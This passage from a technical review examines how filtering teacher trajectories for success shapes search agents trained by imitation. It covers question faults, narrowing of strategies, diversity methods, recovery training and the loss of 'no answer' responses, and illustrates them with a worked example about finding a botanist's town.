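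Answer forcing is riskier for research questions. A teacher that already knows the answer is Brennvik can search for the town's name and work backwards to confirm the clues, which a student cannot do. AgentBank does not use answer forcing for its three question-answering tasks with a search tool. Song and colleagues still discard GPT-4's failures on those tasks, so about 9,700 of AgentBank's trajectories could carry the bias that the dataset was meant to reduce.

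In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the teacher advice based on its earlier attempts rather than showing it the answer. The teacher, GPT-5.1, first attempts a web task. A separate stage then summarises what went wrong and how to recover, and the teacher sees this reflection at every step of its next attempt. The process stops after two successes or five rounds. The researchers remove the reflections before training the student.

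The method was tested on more than 1,500 tasks that the teacher had failed in the first round. By the fifth round, the teacher had succeeded twice on 33.6% of them with reflections and on 20.9% without. Reflections thus produced two usable demonstrations for roughly 190 more tasks, but two-thirds of the failed tasks still had fewer than two successes.

The benefit to the student was less consistent. Liu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models in the same way, one on data collected with reflections and one on data collected without them:

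| Benchmark | Score without reflections | Score with reflections | Reduction in steps on solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 83.3% | 82.7% | 12.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 60.8% | 59.4% | 17.8% |
| WebTailBench | 50.1% | 55.4% | 19.7% |

The student's accuracy improved only on WebTailBench, a set of complex tasks that often span several steps or websites. Extra examples from difficult tasks should help most there. But reflections also shortened the training trajectories from an average of 16.2 steps to 13.7, so the improvement could come from harder tasks, more direct demonstrations, or both.

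Removing the reflections can also teach the student to search for things it has no way of knowing. In the botanist example, a reflection might contain a warning that the whaler's cook is the wrong man and a suggestion to search for the moss. The resulting trajectory would show a good first query that the student could have thought of from the question. If the reflection instead contained the name Marit Oldervik, the student would learn to search for a name that had not yet appeared in its context. RMSWeb checks that the teacher succeeded and that its trajectory is complete, free of loops and between 3 and 30 steps long, but none of those checks would catch such a search.

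Ding and colleagues also replace brute-force sampling with guidance, using Socratic hints to help a model reason through difficult problems. Like reflections, the hints save computation because the model no longer has to succeed by chance without help.

### Questions that no model solves

Some questions have a solve rate of zero because they are faulty. Dropping them removes errors from the data, so part of the shift towards easy questions may be an improvement. *SlimSearcher* excludes questions that the teacher never solves, citing the noise that impossible tasks might introduce.

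Reflection's team found several such faults while preparing questions for Beam. Some questions depended on pages that its search service had not indexed or that were behind a CAPTCHA. Others had a wrong reference answer, contradictory clues, or more than one answer that fitted the clues. The judge also graded some equivalent answers differently. Li and colleagues similarly point out that if the evidence is not in the collection, one cannot judge the quality of the search from a failure.

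How safely developers can treat an unsolved question as faulty depends on the number of attempts. Suppose the example also contained 50 questions with wrong reference answers, which the teacher never matches:

| Attempts per question | Sound questions still unsolved | Faulty questions | Faulty share of unsolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 188 | 50 | 21% |
| 16 | 88 | 50 | 36% |
| 64 | 8 | 50 | 87% |

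A rule that drops every question still unsolved after four attempts would discard nearly four sound questions for each faulty one. Experiments also show that many first failures are recoverable. Liu and colleagues' teacher eventually succeeded twice on a third of the tasks it had first failed. Students restarted partway through GPT-4's failed attempts solved some WebShop tasks that GPT-4 could not. In mathematics, Tong and colleagues found that, with enough attempts, a 7-billion-parameter model reached the correct answer on more than 99% of a sample of competition problems.

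Sampling more attempts per question can also let in questions with wrong reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong and the teacher matches it 3% of the time, 16 attempts have a 39% chance of producing at least one false success. The filter would keep that trajectory and discard any attempt that found the correct answer. Sampling hard questions more often therefore requires better checks on the questions.

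Reflection uses failed attempts to check its questions. The team samples several attempts at each question and looks for answers that occur more than once. A model then compares each common alternative with the reference and flags the question if it rates the alternative higher or finds that neither or both satisfy the clues. If most attempts at the botanist question gave the same town, but not Brennvik, the developers would have reason to suspect the reference answer. Scattered wrong answers would suggest that the question was simply hard.

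For reinforcement learning, the team also compares a strong model with a weak one. It keeps a question if the strong model's solve rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never solves it. If the weak model matches the reference answer more often than the strong one, that answer may be a plausible mistake. Unlike the four-attempt rule in *SlimSearcher*, this test does not discard a question just because a model fails it.

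## Whether students inherit a narrow set of search habits

Training on successes can also narrow the range of search strategies a student uses. The student learns the strategies its teacher uses most, and the success filter then keeps a larger share of those that succeed more often. Developers can weaken the filter's effect by changing which trajectories they keep, but to change the habits that come from the teacher, they need a different teacher or a different way of sampling from the current one.

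### How a preference grows

Suppose a teacher makes 100 attempts, 80 with strategy A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and 20 with strategy B, which succeeds 30% of the time. Then 48 attempts succeed with A and 6 with B, so A makes up 89% of the kept trajectories. A student trained on all the attempts would inherit the teacher's 80% preference for A, and filtering for success adds nine percentage points to it.

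If the student copies this mix, carries out each strategy as well as the teacher did and then trains on its own successes, A's share rises to 94%. Each round multiplies the odds of A by the ratio of the two success rates:

odds of A after n rounds = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.3)ⁿ = 4 × 2ⁿ

Shi and colleagues warn that repeated self-training can settle too early on a few ways of working.

Losing B does harm only if B solves questions that A cannot. If A has a 60% chance on every question and B a 30% chance, A is always the better choice. But suppose A always solves 60% of the questions and never the rest, while B always solves a different 30%. The shares of kept trajectories are the same as before. If the student cannot tell which strategy a question needs, its results change as follows:

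| Model | Attempts that use A | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 80% | 54% | 85% |
| Student after one round | 89% | 57% | 78% |
| Student after two rounds | 94% | 58% | 72% |

The student becomes more accurate on a single attempt, but the range of questions it can solve shrinks. A developer who measures only single-attempt accuracy would not notice the narrower range.

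Every kept trajectory for a question that only B solves uses B, so a student that can recognise such questions would learn to use B on them. Keeping only one success per question also helps, and with 16 attempts at each question would raise B's share of the data to about a third.

### Evidence that habits pass to students

The clearest evidence that a teacher's habits matter comes from command-line agents. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* compared four teachers on about 8,100 tasks that all of them had solved, so differences in correctness or task difficulty could not explain the results. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four on the test benchmark, at 69.4%, but its 32-billion-parameter student scored only about 15%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%, and its student scored 20.6%.

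The researchers attribute the difference to how often each teacher looked at a file or folder before acting on it. DeepSeek did so for 13.4% of its actions and Claude for 2.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude to inspect files first, its rate rose to 6.6% and its student's score rose to 19.5%. Filtering for success would not have revealed this problem, since all the trajectories were successful.

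Search agents differ in similar ways. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, gave three possible teachers the same questions:

| Teacher | Searches per question | Pages opened per question | Page openings as a share of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.48 | 1.19 | 21.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 3.87 | 1.05 | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.90 | 6.24 | 34.4% |

Stronger models reportedly often use what they already know to narrow the possible answers in the first step, and then need only a quick check. A small student model can copy the quick check but may lack the knowledge that made it sufficient. A strategy that works 60% of the time for the teacher might therefore work much less often for the student.

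Wu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B as their teacher for this reason. Their 8-billion-parameter student, trained on about 4,000 of the teacher's correct trajectories, matched or beat a student that an earlier project, WebExplorer, had trained on 13,000. The two projects also used different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the teacher's habits. Wu and colleagues also did not train a student on each teacher's trajectories and compare how often the students opened pages.

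A filter can also change the mix of actions. In their data, page openings made up 33% of tool calls across all the teacher's trajectories and 40% in the correct ones. Here the filter favours reading over repeated searching, which may well be useful. But hard questions tend to need more searches, so some of the change probably comes from the filter removing those questions.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) measured a student model's habits after training, though in coding rather than browsing. It compared ten coding agents by their sequences of actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test. From these sequences alone, a classifier identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, had learned from the trajectories of another, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their mixes of actions were more alike than those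 of any other pair, and both were unusually likely to run a test immediately after creating a file.

The student's actions were also 0.41 bits more concentrated than its teacher's. This figure is the difference in entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its actions:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log₂ p(v)

p(v) is the share of the agent's actions that are of type v. A drop of 0.41 bits is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 25% fewer action types. The result covers only one teacher and one student, and it does not show whether the filter, the imitation or the student's smaller size caused the drop. A narrower repertoire isn't always a weakness. Oderinwale found that the newer Claude models used fewer distinct procedures than the older ones and solved more tasks.

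*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that, in a set of board games, ordinary fine-tuning often reduced the variety of a model's moves more than its accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position partly prevented this. Keeping only one success per question may therefore narrow the student's search habits, because the student trains on only one way to solve each question.

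None of these studies compared the search strategies of a browsing student trained on all trajectories with those of one trained only on successes. The closest result is from WebShop, where the student trained only on GPT-4's successes returned to the search page less than half as often as the one trained on all of GPT-4's trajectories. To test this in browsing, researchers would need to give both students the same questions many times and count the different routes that led to correct answers.

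### Keeping only the shortest success

Some developers narrow the data further by keeping only the shortest correct trajectory for each question. *Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) does this to train a search agent that works on several parts of a question at once. *Search-E1* (2026), in which a model learns from its own attempts, similarly picks the successful attempt with the fewest searches in most cases, then uses an outline of it to guide further training.

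The argument for this rule is efficiency. Each search takes time and money, and if two trajectories reach the same answer, the extra steps in the longer one may be waste that the student would learn to repeat. The comparison of shortest and longest successes on command-line tasks gives some support, but the 32-billion-parameter student scored only 1.2 points higher when trained on the shortest ones, a difference of about one task.

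Keeping only the shortest success can almost eliminate a slower strategy. In the version of the example where A and B can both solve every question, B might always take more steps than A. The shortest success then uses B only if every attempt with A fails and at least one with B succeeds. With four attempts per question, B makes up 3% of the data, compared with 11% if the developer picks a success at random. With 16 attempts, B almost disappears. Sampling more attempts adds more hard questions to the data, but under this rule it also removes more of the slower strategy. B still appears in the data for questions that A cannot solve.

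The shortest success may also be a lucky guess. In the botanist example, the rule would discard a trajectory in which the agent confirms where Signe's school was and keep a shorter one in which the agent reads the obituary and guesses Brennvik.

The OPPO team's agent averaged 60.4 steps on BrowseComp and answered about 44% of questions correctly, while MiroThinker-v1.0 averaged 206 steps and answered 41.2% correctly. But the OPPO agent made 3.5 tool calls per step, or about 211 per question, while MiroThinker made one per step. The two agents therefore made about the same number of calls, and the OPPO agent took fewer steps because it ran calls in parallel. The main experiments also don't include an agent trained without the shortest-success rule, so they don't show the rule's effect.

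### Using several teachers

If one teacher has narrow habits, adding others should broaden the data. *Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) makes this argument by splitting each teacher's bias into a part that all teachers share, b_sys, and a part of its own. If the individual parts are independent and average zero, the expected squared bias with m teachers is

‖b_sys‖² + σ² / m

where σ² is the average squared size of the individual parts. More teachers shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. The filter's preference for strategies that often work belongs to the first term, because it applies to every teacher's trajectories.

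The results of mixing teachers vary. Adding GPT-3.5's trajectories to GPT-4's improved the WebShop student that restarted from them, although that student also received more attempts. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) found that a student with four expert teachers outscored a student with one general teacher, by 46.9% to 40.4% on a logic test and 74.2% to 69.9% on a coding test. Each expert covered a different field, so this result supports using specialised teachers more than it supports varying search habits.

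*Falcon-H1R* (2026) trained a reasoning model and found that mixing teachers made the student's output more varied but its scores lower than those of the best single-teacher student. The developers suspect that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted. Trajectories can also come from a team of agents with separate roles, such as planning and checking. Shi and colleagues consider these trajectories longer and more diverse than a single agent's, but also more resource-intensive to produce and sensitive to prompt wording.

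### Asking for different approaches

A developer can also ask one model for more variety. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model list several approaches to a programming problem before solving it. The model then received each approach as an instruction and wrote a solution as if it had thought of the approach itself. The student trained on these solutions without seeing the instructions.

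The model had solved each training problem at most twice in 64 ordinary attempts. The table shows average results on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Attempts per training problem | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Correct, from ordinary sampling | 4 | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Correct, from ordinary sampling | 64 | 1.8% | 6.5% |
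| Correct, from listed approaches | 4 | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| Incorrect, from listed approaches | 4 | 5.4% | 14.8% |

Varied solutions helped far more than making 16 times as many ordinary attempts, even when all the varied solutions were wrong. Gurung and colleagues chose problems where the model's usual approach fails, so the benefit would probably be smaller on easier problems. The same idea could work for browsing. A developer could ask the teacher for several starting points for the botanist question, such as the moss, the ship and the school, and run a separate search from each.

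### Rewarding more than one successful route

Direct Diversity Optimization (DDO) adds variety after supervised fine-tuning. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. The researchers take a successful trajectory and return the environment to as many as five points along it.
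2. At each point, a larger model proposes up to three different actions and continues from each until the task ends.
3. The student trains on pairs of actions from the same point. If one led to success and the other to failure, training favours the successful one, as in DPO.
4. If both led to success, training moves their probabilities towards a more even split.

For each successful action j, let r(j) be its probability under the fine-tuned model, scaled so that the successful actions sum to one. The target probability is

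q(j) = r(j)^α / Σₕ r(h)^α

With α = 1, the training target keeps the model's existing relative probabilities for successful actions, and with α = 0 it makes them all equally likely. Ko and colleagues set α to 0.5. If the model chooses one successful action 80% of the time and another 20%, the target is 67% and 33%. This reduces the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, whereas one round of filtering in the earlier example raised them to 8:1.

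DDO was tested on WebShop with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The last column shows the number of different successful routes divided by the number of attempts.

| Training | Success rate | Different successful routes per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 26% | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 26% | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, then DDO | 36% | 0.22 |

Fine-tuning on successes increased the number of successful routes, so it doesn't always narrow what a weak model can do. DPO then reduced the variety of routes without raising the success rate, while DDO increased both.

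These WebShop results rest on small samples. The success rates come from 50 shopping sessions, so DDO's lead over DPO is five purchases. The route counts, about 13 different routes for DDO and 7 for DPO, come from three sessions with 20 attempts each. Two routes also count as different if the agent searches in the same way but buys different products.

DDO also did better than further imitation of successful routes. In two simple grid-based games, the DDO student solved 96% of tasks, while a student fine-tuned further on the same successful actions for the same number of training steps solved 64%. The DDO student found 0.50 different successful routes per attempt, and the imitation student found 0.44. Much of DDO's advantage therefore came from learning which actions fail, as well as from seeing several that work.

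In one of these games, the researchers also replaced a single action in successful attempts and let each student continue. The DDO student still completed the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO student.

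## Whether successful trajectories teach recovery from search errors

Ko and colleagues swapped one action in a successful attempt and let the student continue, which tested recovery from a mistake they had introduced. In ordinary use, a browsing agent has to recover from its own mistakes, usually without being told it has made one. Training on successful attempts gives it practice at this only if the teacher made similar mistakes and recovered from them.

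### Errors the teacher did not make

During supervised fine-tuning, the student predicts each step from a history the teacher wrote, but in use it works from its own. If it settles on the wrong botanist at turn 4, every later turn has that choice in its context, and the training data may contain nothing like it. Imitation learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, argue that it matters especially for small tool-using models, which often make invalid calls and then have no example of what to do next.

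A rough calculation shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an agent makes a serious error on a share ε of its turns and repairs a share ρ of those errors, and that any error it doesn't repair costs it the question. Over T turns, its solve rate is

(1 − ε(1 − ρ))^T

Suppose a search takes 50 turns, and the teacher makes an error on 0.5% of turns and the student on 2%. If the teacher repairs half of its errors, it solves 88% of the questions. But 78% of its searches contain no error, so only about 12% of its successes include a recovery. The student makes at least one error in 64% of its searches. It solves 36% of the questions if it never repairs an error and 61% if it repairs half.

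The success filter also changes which recoveries the student sees. If the teacher makes errors of type e with frequency f(e) and repairs a share ρ(e) of them, then among successes with a single error

P(e | kept) = f(e) ρ(e) / Σₕ f(h) ρ(h)

Among equally common errors, successful trajectories contain the fewest recoveries from those that are hardest to recover from. Suppose the teacher sends a badly worded query as often as it settles on the wrong person, and recovers from the first error 90% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Its successful trajectories will then contain nine recoveries from a bad query for every two from a wrong person.

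The restarts in WebShop only partly address this problem, because Lan and colleagues had the student continue from states the teacher had reached. A student that makes different errors needs examples that start from states it has reached itself.

### Three searches for the same town

In a clean success, the agent looking for the botanist starts with the moss, finds Marit Oldervik, traces her sister Signe and answers "Brennvik".

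In a successful trajectory with a detour, the agent opens the biography of the whaler's cook, wrongly identifies him as the botanist and spends ten turns looking for his sister. It then notices that no page connects him with a moss, drops him and goes on to find Brennvik. In a failed trajectory, the agent spends the same ten turns on the cook, never checks whether he is connected with a moss and answers with the town where his sister kept a shop.

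The detour and the failure are identical until the agent recovers by checking the moss. The clean success contains no recovery because the agent had no error to recover from. A success filter removes only the failure, but rules that also demand a clean process, such as bans on repeated queries or failed tool calls, can remove the detour too. A rule that keeps only the shortest success can do the same. The student would then see the agent find Marit Oldervik without ever seeing it give up on the cook.

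### Recovering from failed computer tasks

The most direct experiments on recovery used agents that operate desktop software, work at a command line or analyse satellite data, so their results may not carry over fully to web search.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, trained a computer-use agent, which operates a desktop through screenshots, mouse, keyboard and typed commands. They joined tasks from a benchmark called MyPCBench into long workflows in which one task's output feeds the next. Because they knew the correct value at every step, they could trace a failed run back to the first mistake that the agent never undid. They built the training data as follows:

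1. Six agents attempt the workflows, and the researchers keep the failed runs.
2. The researchers restore each failed run at points from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake.
3. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the model they intend to train, continues from there with a hint. The first hint identifies the bad step, and later ones add the evidence against it and the data it affected. If the model fails eight times at each level of hint, a teacher gets one attempt.
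4. The researchers keep the first continuation that completes the task and remove the hint, along with anything in the continuation that gives it away.
5. The student trains on the continuation, with the failed steps as context.

This produced 8,577 recovery trajectories. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on ordinary successes from the same workflows, matched for total tokens. The table shows how each student did when it took over the untrained model's failed runs and when it started tasks from scratch. A task counts as completed if the student finished it in at least one of three runs.

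| Training data | Noticed the earlier error | Completed the failed task | Completed MyPCBench tasks from scratch | Completed Odysseys tasks from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Ordinary successes | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on ordinary successes improved the student's ability to notice errors by only 3.7 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for training on recoveries. Both students still failed almost every task they took over, but the recovery-trained student met more of the individual requirements, scoring 16.1% on average, compared with 10.7% for the student trained on ordinary successes.

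When six agents resumed their own failed runs, they often identified a mistake but left the damaged file or record as it was. They completed 15.6% of the runs in which they recognised the problem and 12.2% of those in which they did not.

Recovery training also helped more than training on ordinary successes when tasks had no inherited error. On Odysseys, which is the closest of these tests to browsing because its 200 tasks use live websites, the recovery-trained student completed about 13 more tasks. The hints may explain part of this gain, because they helped the model finish work it might otherwise have failed. The recovery data may therefore cover harder steps than the ordinary successes do.

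A teacher's overall ability is a poor guide to how often its successes demonstrate recovery. Kimi-K3, a large open-weight model, completed 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks from scratch but detected at most 18.5% of its earlier errors at any of the six restart points. The much weaker OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% of the tasks and detected up to 26.1% of its errors. A teacher like Kimi-K3 could supply thousands of successful trajectories that contain few examples of an agent detecting its earlier errors.

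Clear evidence of a mistake also tended to appear late, with a median delay of 17 steps. In 60% of the cases where such evidence appeared, it appeared only at the last step. Most of the mistakes were in planning or in reading the screen, such as choosing records from the wrong year. Identifying the wrong botanist is a similar error, because every later query still runs normally.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Recovery* that computer-use agents can recover more often than they do by default. They led agents off a path known to succeed, then tested whether the agents could restore the earlier state by replaying the remaining actions of the successful run and checking for the same result. Agents that simply continued rarely restored the state, while agents given explicit instructions and a target state did so more than ten times as often.

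Training therefore has to teach, in part, when to go back. This probably applies even more to web search, where going back is easy. An agent can reopen its results page at once, but the wrong name remains in its context, and the agent has to decide to stop relying on it.

### A teacher that continues from the student's failures

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a command-line agent, Qwen3.5-9B, on its own failed attempts followed by a stronger model's repairs. The agent attempts each task inside a virtual machine, and the researchers save the machine's state when the agent fails. The stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continues from that state. It is told that the attempt failed, but not which tests failed.

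During data collection, the teacher follows a set procedure of inspecting what the failed attempt left behind, rereading the task, working out what went wrong, and deciding what to keep. The researchers keep a continuation only if it passes the task's tests, is correctly formatted, breaks none of the task's rules and doesn't loop through the same failing commands. The student then trains only on the teacher's tokens, with its own failed attempt as context.

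Fine-tuning on about 6,000 of these recoveries raised the student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 20.2% to 25.8%, or about five more tasks out of 89. Xie and colleagues did not compare this student with one fine-tuned on the same teacher's ordinary successes, so some or all of the gain could come from imitating a much stronger model.

The reinforcement learning comparison is more informative. Standard GRPO brought the score to 28.0%. The recovery version, which starts two of every ten groups of attempts from the model's own recent failures, reached 34.8%, or about six more tasks. Because the failures come from the current model, it practices recovering from the errors it is making now. Fixed training data cannot keep up with these errors, since a model that has learned from one set of recoveries will start to fail in other ways.

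The student's training examples include a message saying that its previous attempt failed, which limits what this method can show about search. An agent that has settled on the whaler's cook receives no such message. Hu and colleagues' training examples contain no warning, so the student has to notice the problem as well as fix it, as it would in a search.

### Showing errors without teaching them

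Ouyang and colleagues tested whether errors in successful runs are worth keeping at all. Their agents answer questions about satellite data by writing Python code that calls specialised tools. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on three sets of 1,200 trajectories, each with 100 trajectories for the same 12 tasks:

- The error-free set contains manually checked solutions, with reasoning written by a 32-billion-parameter teacher.
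- The unmasked set contains the teacher's own successful runs, including failed steps and the recoveries that followed.
- The masked set contains the same runs as the unmasked set, but the student doesn't train on the steps that caused an error. They remain in its context, together with the error messages.

The table shows results on 176 other tasks. The error rate is the share of a student's actions that triggered an error message or broke a rule of the environment.

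| Training data | 4-billion-parameter student: accuracy | Error rate | 8-billion-parameter student: accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 45.8% | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Errors, unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Errors, masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Training on perfect demonstrations made both students more accurate but also raised their error rates, probably because they had not learned how to avoid making another error after the first. Training on runs with errors gave better results, even when the students also trained on the errors themselves. Masking the errors added another 4.0 points for the smaller student (about seven tasks) and 1.7 points for the larger one (about three tasks).

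All the runs with errors ended in the correct answer, so an ordinary success filter would have kept them. The result is therefore evidence against requiring error-free trajectories, but not against filtering for success.

Variety may explain some of the difference between the error-free set and the others, since a hundred checked solutions to the same task are likely to resemble each other more closely than a hundred runs with different mistakes. The masked and unmasked sets contain the same runs, so comparing them is fairer, though the gains there are smaller.

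Masking is also easier in this setting than in search, because a failed program returns an error message. A search for the wrong botanist doesn't, so a search developer would have to rely on a judge to decide which steps to mask, and the judge might mislabel some, as Slinko and colleagues found.

### Setbacks in the training of web and research agents

Some developers already keep setbacks in the data they use to train research agents. In *AREX-2*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent partly on long runs from machine-learning engineering and competitive programming. In these tasks, an agent submits a solution, sees a score and tries again, often over hundreds of tool calls.

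They keep a run if its best score is high enough and the agent followed the task's rules, even if many rounds made things worse. The failed rounds stay in the student's context, but the student trains only on decisions that make progress, such as diagnosing a failure, repairing it or switching to another approach. Calls that return nothing new and turns that nearly repeat earlier ones receive no loss. This resembles the masking in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, but it also masks wasted steps that trigger no error.

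Qian and colleagues added these runs to the unchanged deep-research data from their previous model, AREX. None of the new runs involves a research question. The resulting agent scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 82.5% for an AREX model with 122 billion parameters. It also made better use of extra time, with accuracy rising from 64.8% at an average of 47 model calls per question to 84.0% at 143. When the two models had similar budgets, it scored more than 12 points higher than the larger one. The agent isn't told during a search whether its current answer is right, so it has to decide when to doubt that answer and start again.

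This fits the idea that an agent can learn to handle setbacks in one field and apply the habit in another. But AREX-2 also started from a newer base model, Qwen3.8-27B, and the researchers report no BrowseComp score for that model trained on the old data alone. They did test the base model on a machine-learning benchmark, with the same reference documents and number of rounds, and training raised the score from 68.2% to 81.8%. That comparison doesn't show what the setbacks contributed either, because it doesn't include a student trained on the same runs with the failed rounds removed.

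Hu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBCOT*, build recovery examples for a web agent directly. The agent, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, first trains on its own successful trajectories. The researchers then add three kinds of data:

- For reflection, they find successful trajectories in which the agent loops back to a page it has already seen. They delete the steps in between and have another model rewrite the reasoning as a plan.
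- For branching, a model proposes several actions at each step, predicts what each would lead to and picks the best. The researchers condense this comparison into a paragraph of reasoning for the student.
- For rollback, they take a successful trajectory, choose a page at random and make the agent take a different action on the real website. If this leads to failure, they add a "go back" action and a reason for taking it.

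Only the rollback data shows an agent correcting a visible mistake. Contrary to its name, the reflection data removes the loop and leaves a clean route. The table shows the agent's scores as the researchers add each kind of data. WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live contain tasks on live websites, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that the agent answers by searching.

| Training data | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | SimpleQA |
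|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 5.7% | 25% |
| Successful trajectories | 29.5% | 7.5% | 33% |
| Adding reflection | 31.8% | 17.0% | 49% |
| Adding branching | 34.4% | 15.1% | 52% |
| Adding rollback | 41.0% | 20.8% | 56% |

Rollback brought the largest gain of the three on WebVoyager, 6.7 points. On SimpleQA, the test closest to a research question, it added four points, while the reflection data added 16. More examples of clean routes therefore helped more than practice at backtracking on simple factual searches. The result could differ on BrowseComp, where each question gives an agent many more chances to go wrong. Each row adds both training data and a new kind of reasoning, and the researchers did not test rollback against an equal amount of additional ordinary successful trajectories.

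Hu, Fang and colleagues also conclude that rollback makes the agent faster, but their own formula implies the reverse. They subtract the steps taken with rollback from the steps taken without it, and the difference averages −0.23 over the 59 tasks that both agents solved in different numbers of steps. The agent with rollback therefore took slightly more steps, as one would expect of an agent that checks its work and sometimes turns back.

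### Do long successes already contain enough recovery?

Some evidence supports the objection that special recovery data is unnecessary because long successful searches already include many mistakes. Wang, Feng and colleagues found errors in successful research trajectories as well as in failed ones, and the satellite experiment shows that ordinary successes can teach recovery if nobody removes their failed steps.

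In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) tested how much of a long trajectory a student model should learn from. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 59,000 completed command-line runs, using only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each. The students then attempted every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0 eight times. A success counts as a recovery if the agent diagnosed and fixed something that went wrong during the attempt.

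| Tokens used from each trajectory | Successful attempts | Successes with a recovery | Share with a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 74% |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 74% |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 75% |

Training on the later parts of the runs raised the number of successes with a recovery by about a third, without any data made to teach recovery. A developer who cuts long trajectories short may therefore lose useful examples. But successes without a recovery also rose, from 17 to 27, and the share with a recovery did not increase, so the longer examples seem to have made the student better in general. Showing that it became better at recovering would also require counting the errors it failed to recover from.

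The benefit also ran out between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, when the number of successes with a recovery rose by one while their average length grew from 12.6 steps to 15.1. Dang and colleagues interpret this as over-persistence, meaning the student had learned to continue for longer than necessary.

More selective training worked better. The researchers first trained a student on the first 8,000 tokens of every run, then extended its training to 16,000 tokens only on the half of the long runs to whose later parts the student already assigned the highest probability. The number of successful attempts rose from 110 to 122, and total training time fell by 23%. One possible reason is that the late part of a teacher's run often follows from a history that the student would rarely produce, so learning to continue from it may be of little use.

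The strongest evidence against the objection is the token-matched comparison in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary successes from long workflows helped the student notice errors far less than the same amount of text from recoveries. This agrees with the earlier calculation. A capable teacher makes few errors in the searches it completes, and most of those are easy to fix.

### Learning the errors, or learning to doubt

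Models can also learn the mistakes in recovery data, which is probably why both students lost some accuracy in the satellite experiment when the errors were left unmasked. CUA-Recovery and ReTerm avoid this by training only on the continuation.

The rollback examples in WebCoT are constructed less carefully. Hu, Fang and colleagues' stated training objective covers every action in a trajectory, including the wrong turn they inserted on purpose. A student model could therefore learn to take a wrong turn and then come back. Their results suggest that the benefit outweighed the harm, but masking the wrong turn would be a simple improvement.

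Planted mistakes may also be the wrong ones to train on. Xie and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier command-line project that inserted handwritten errors into its training data. A random wrong click on a website is usually obvious on the next page. A botanist who fits only one of two clues is much easier to mistake for the right answer, and an agent may need several searches to rule him out.

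A student can also learn to doubt too much. In CUA-Recovery, every training example and every state in the recovery test begins with a history that contains an error. A student that always suspected its earlier work would score well at noticing errors, particularly because the judge gives credit for recognizing that something went wrong earlier, even if the agent doesn't identify the actual mistake. The higher scores on tasks started from scratch suggest that excessive doubt did little damage there. In a search, though, the same habit could lead an agent to drop Marit Oldervik just after finding her. Bang and colleagues found that a poor attempt at recovery can cause a run to fail when it might otherwise have succeeded.

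Developers of browsing agents could test for recovery by resuming a student's searches from the point where it settles on a candidate, including some searches where the candidate is right and some where it is wrong. A student that had learned to recover would abandon wrong candidates more often than before training, without abandoning more of the right ones.

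## Whether agents lose the ability to say they found no answer

An agent that has ruled out every candidate should be able to stop and say it found no answer. The success filter drops every search that ends this way, because "I could not find it" never matches a reference answer. Other training data may also lack such examples. OpenResearcher's set of failures left out inconclusive searches, and developers can also leave non-answers out of preference pairs.

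### Good and bad reasons to stop

Some of the dropped searches end in the best response available. In an example from *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to find how many miles of highway there are in the city where the Yongle Emperor greeted a certain guest. The agent identified the city as Nanjing and found the right encyclopedia passage, but the passage did not give the figure. It considered answering 338 kilometres, for which it had no source, and then answered "not enough information". A success filter would discard this search, though it would have kept the search if the agent had guessed and happened to match the reference answer.

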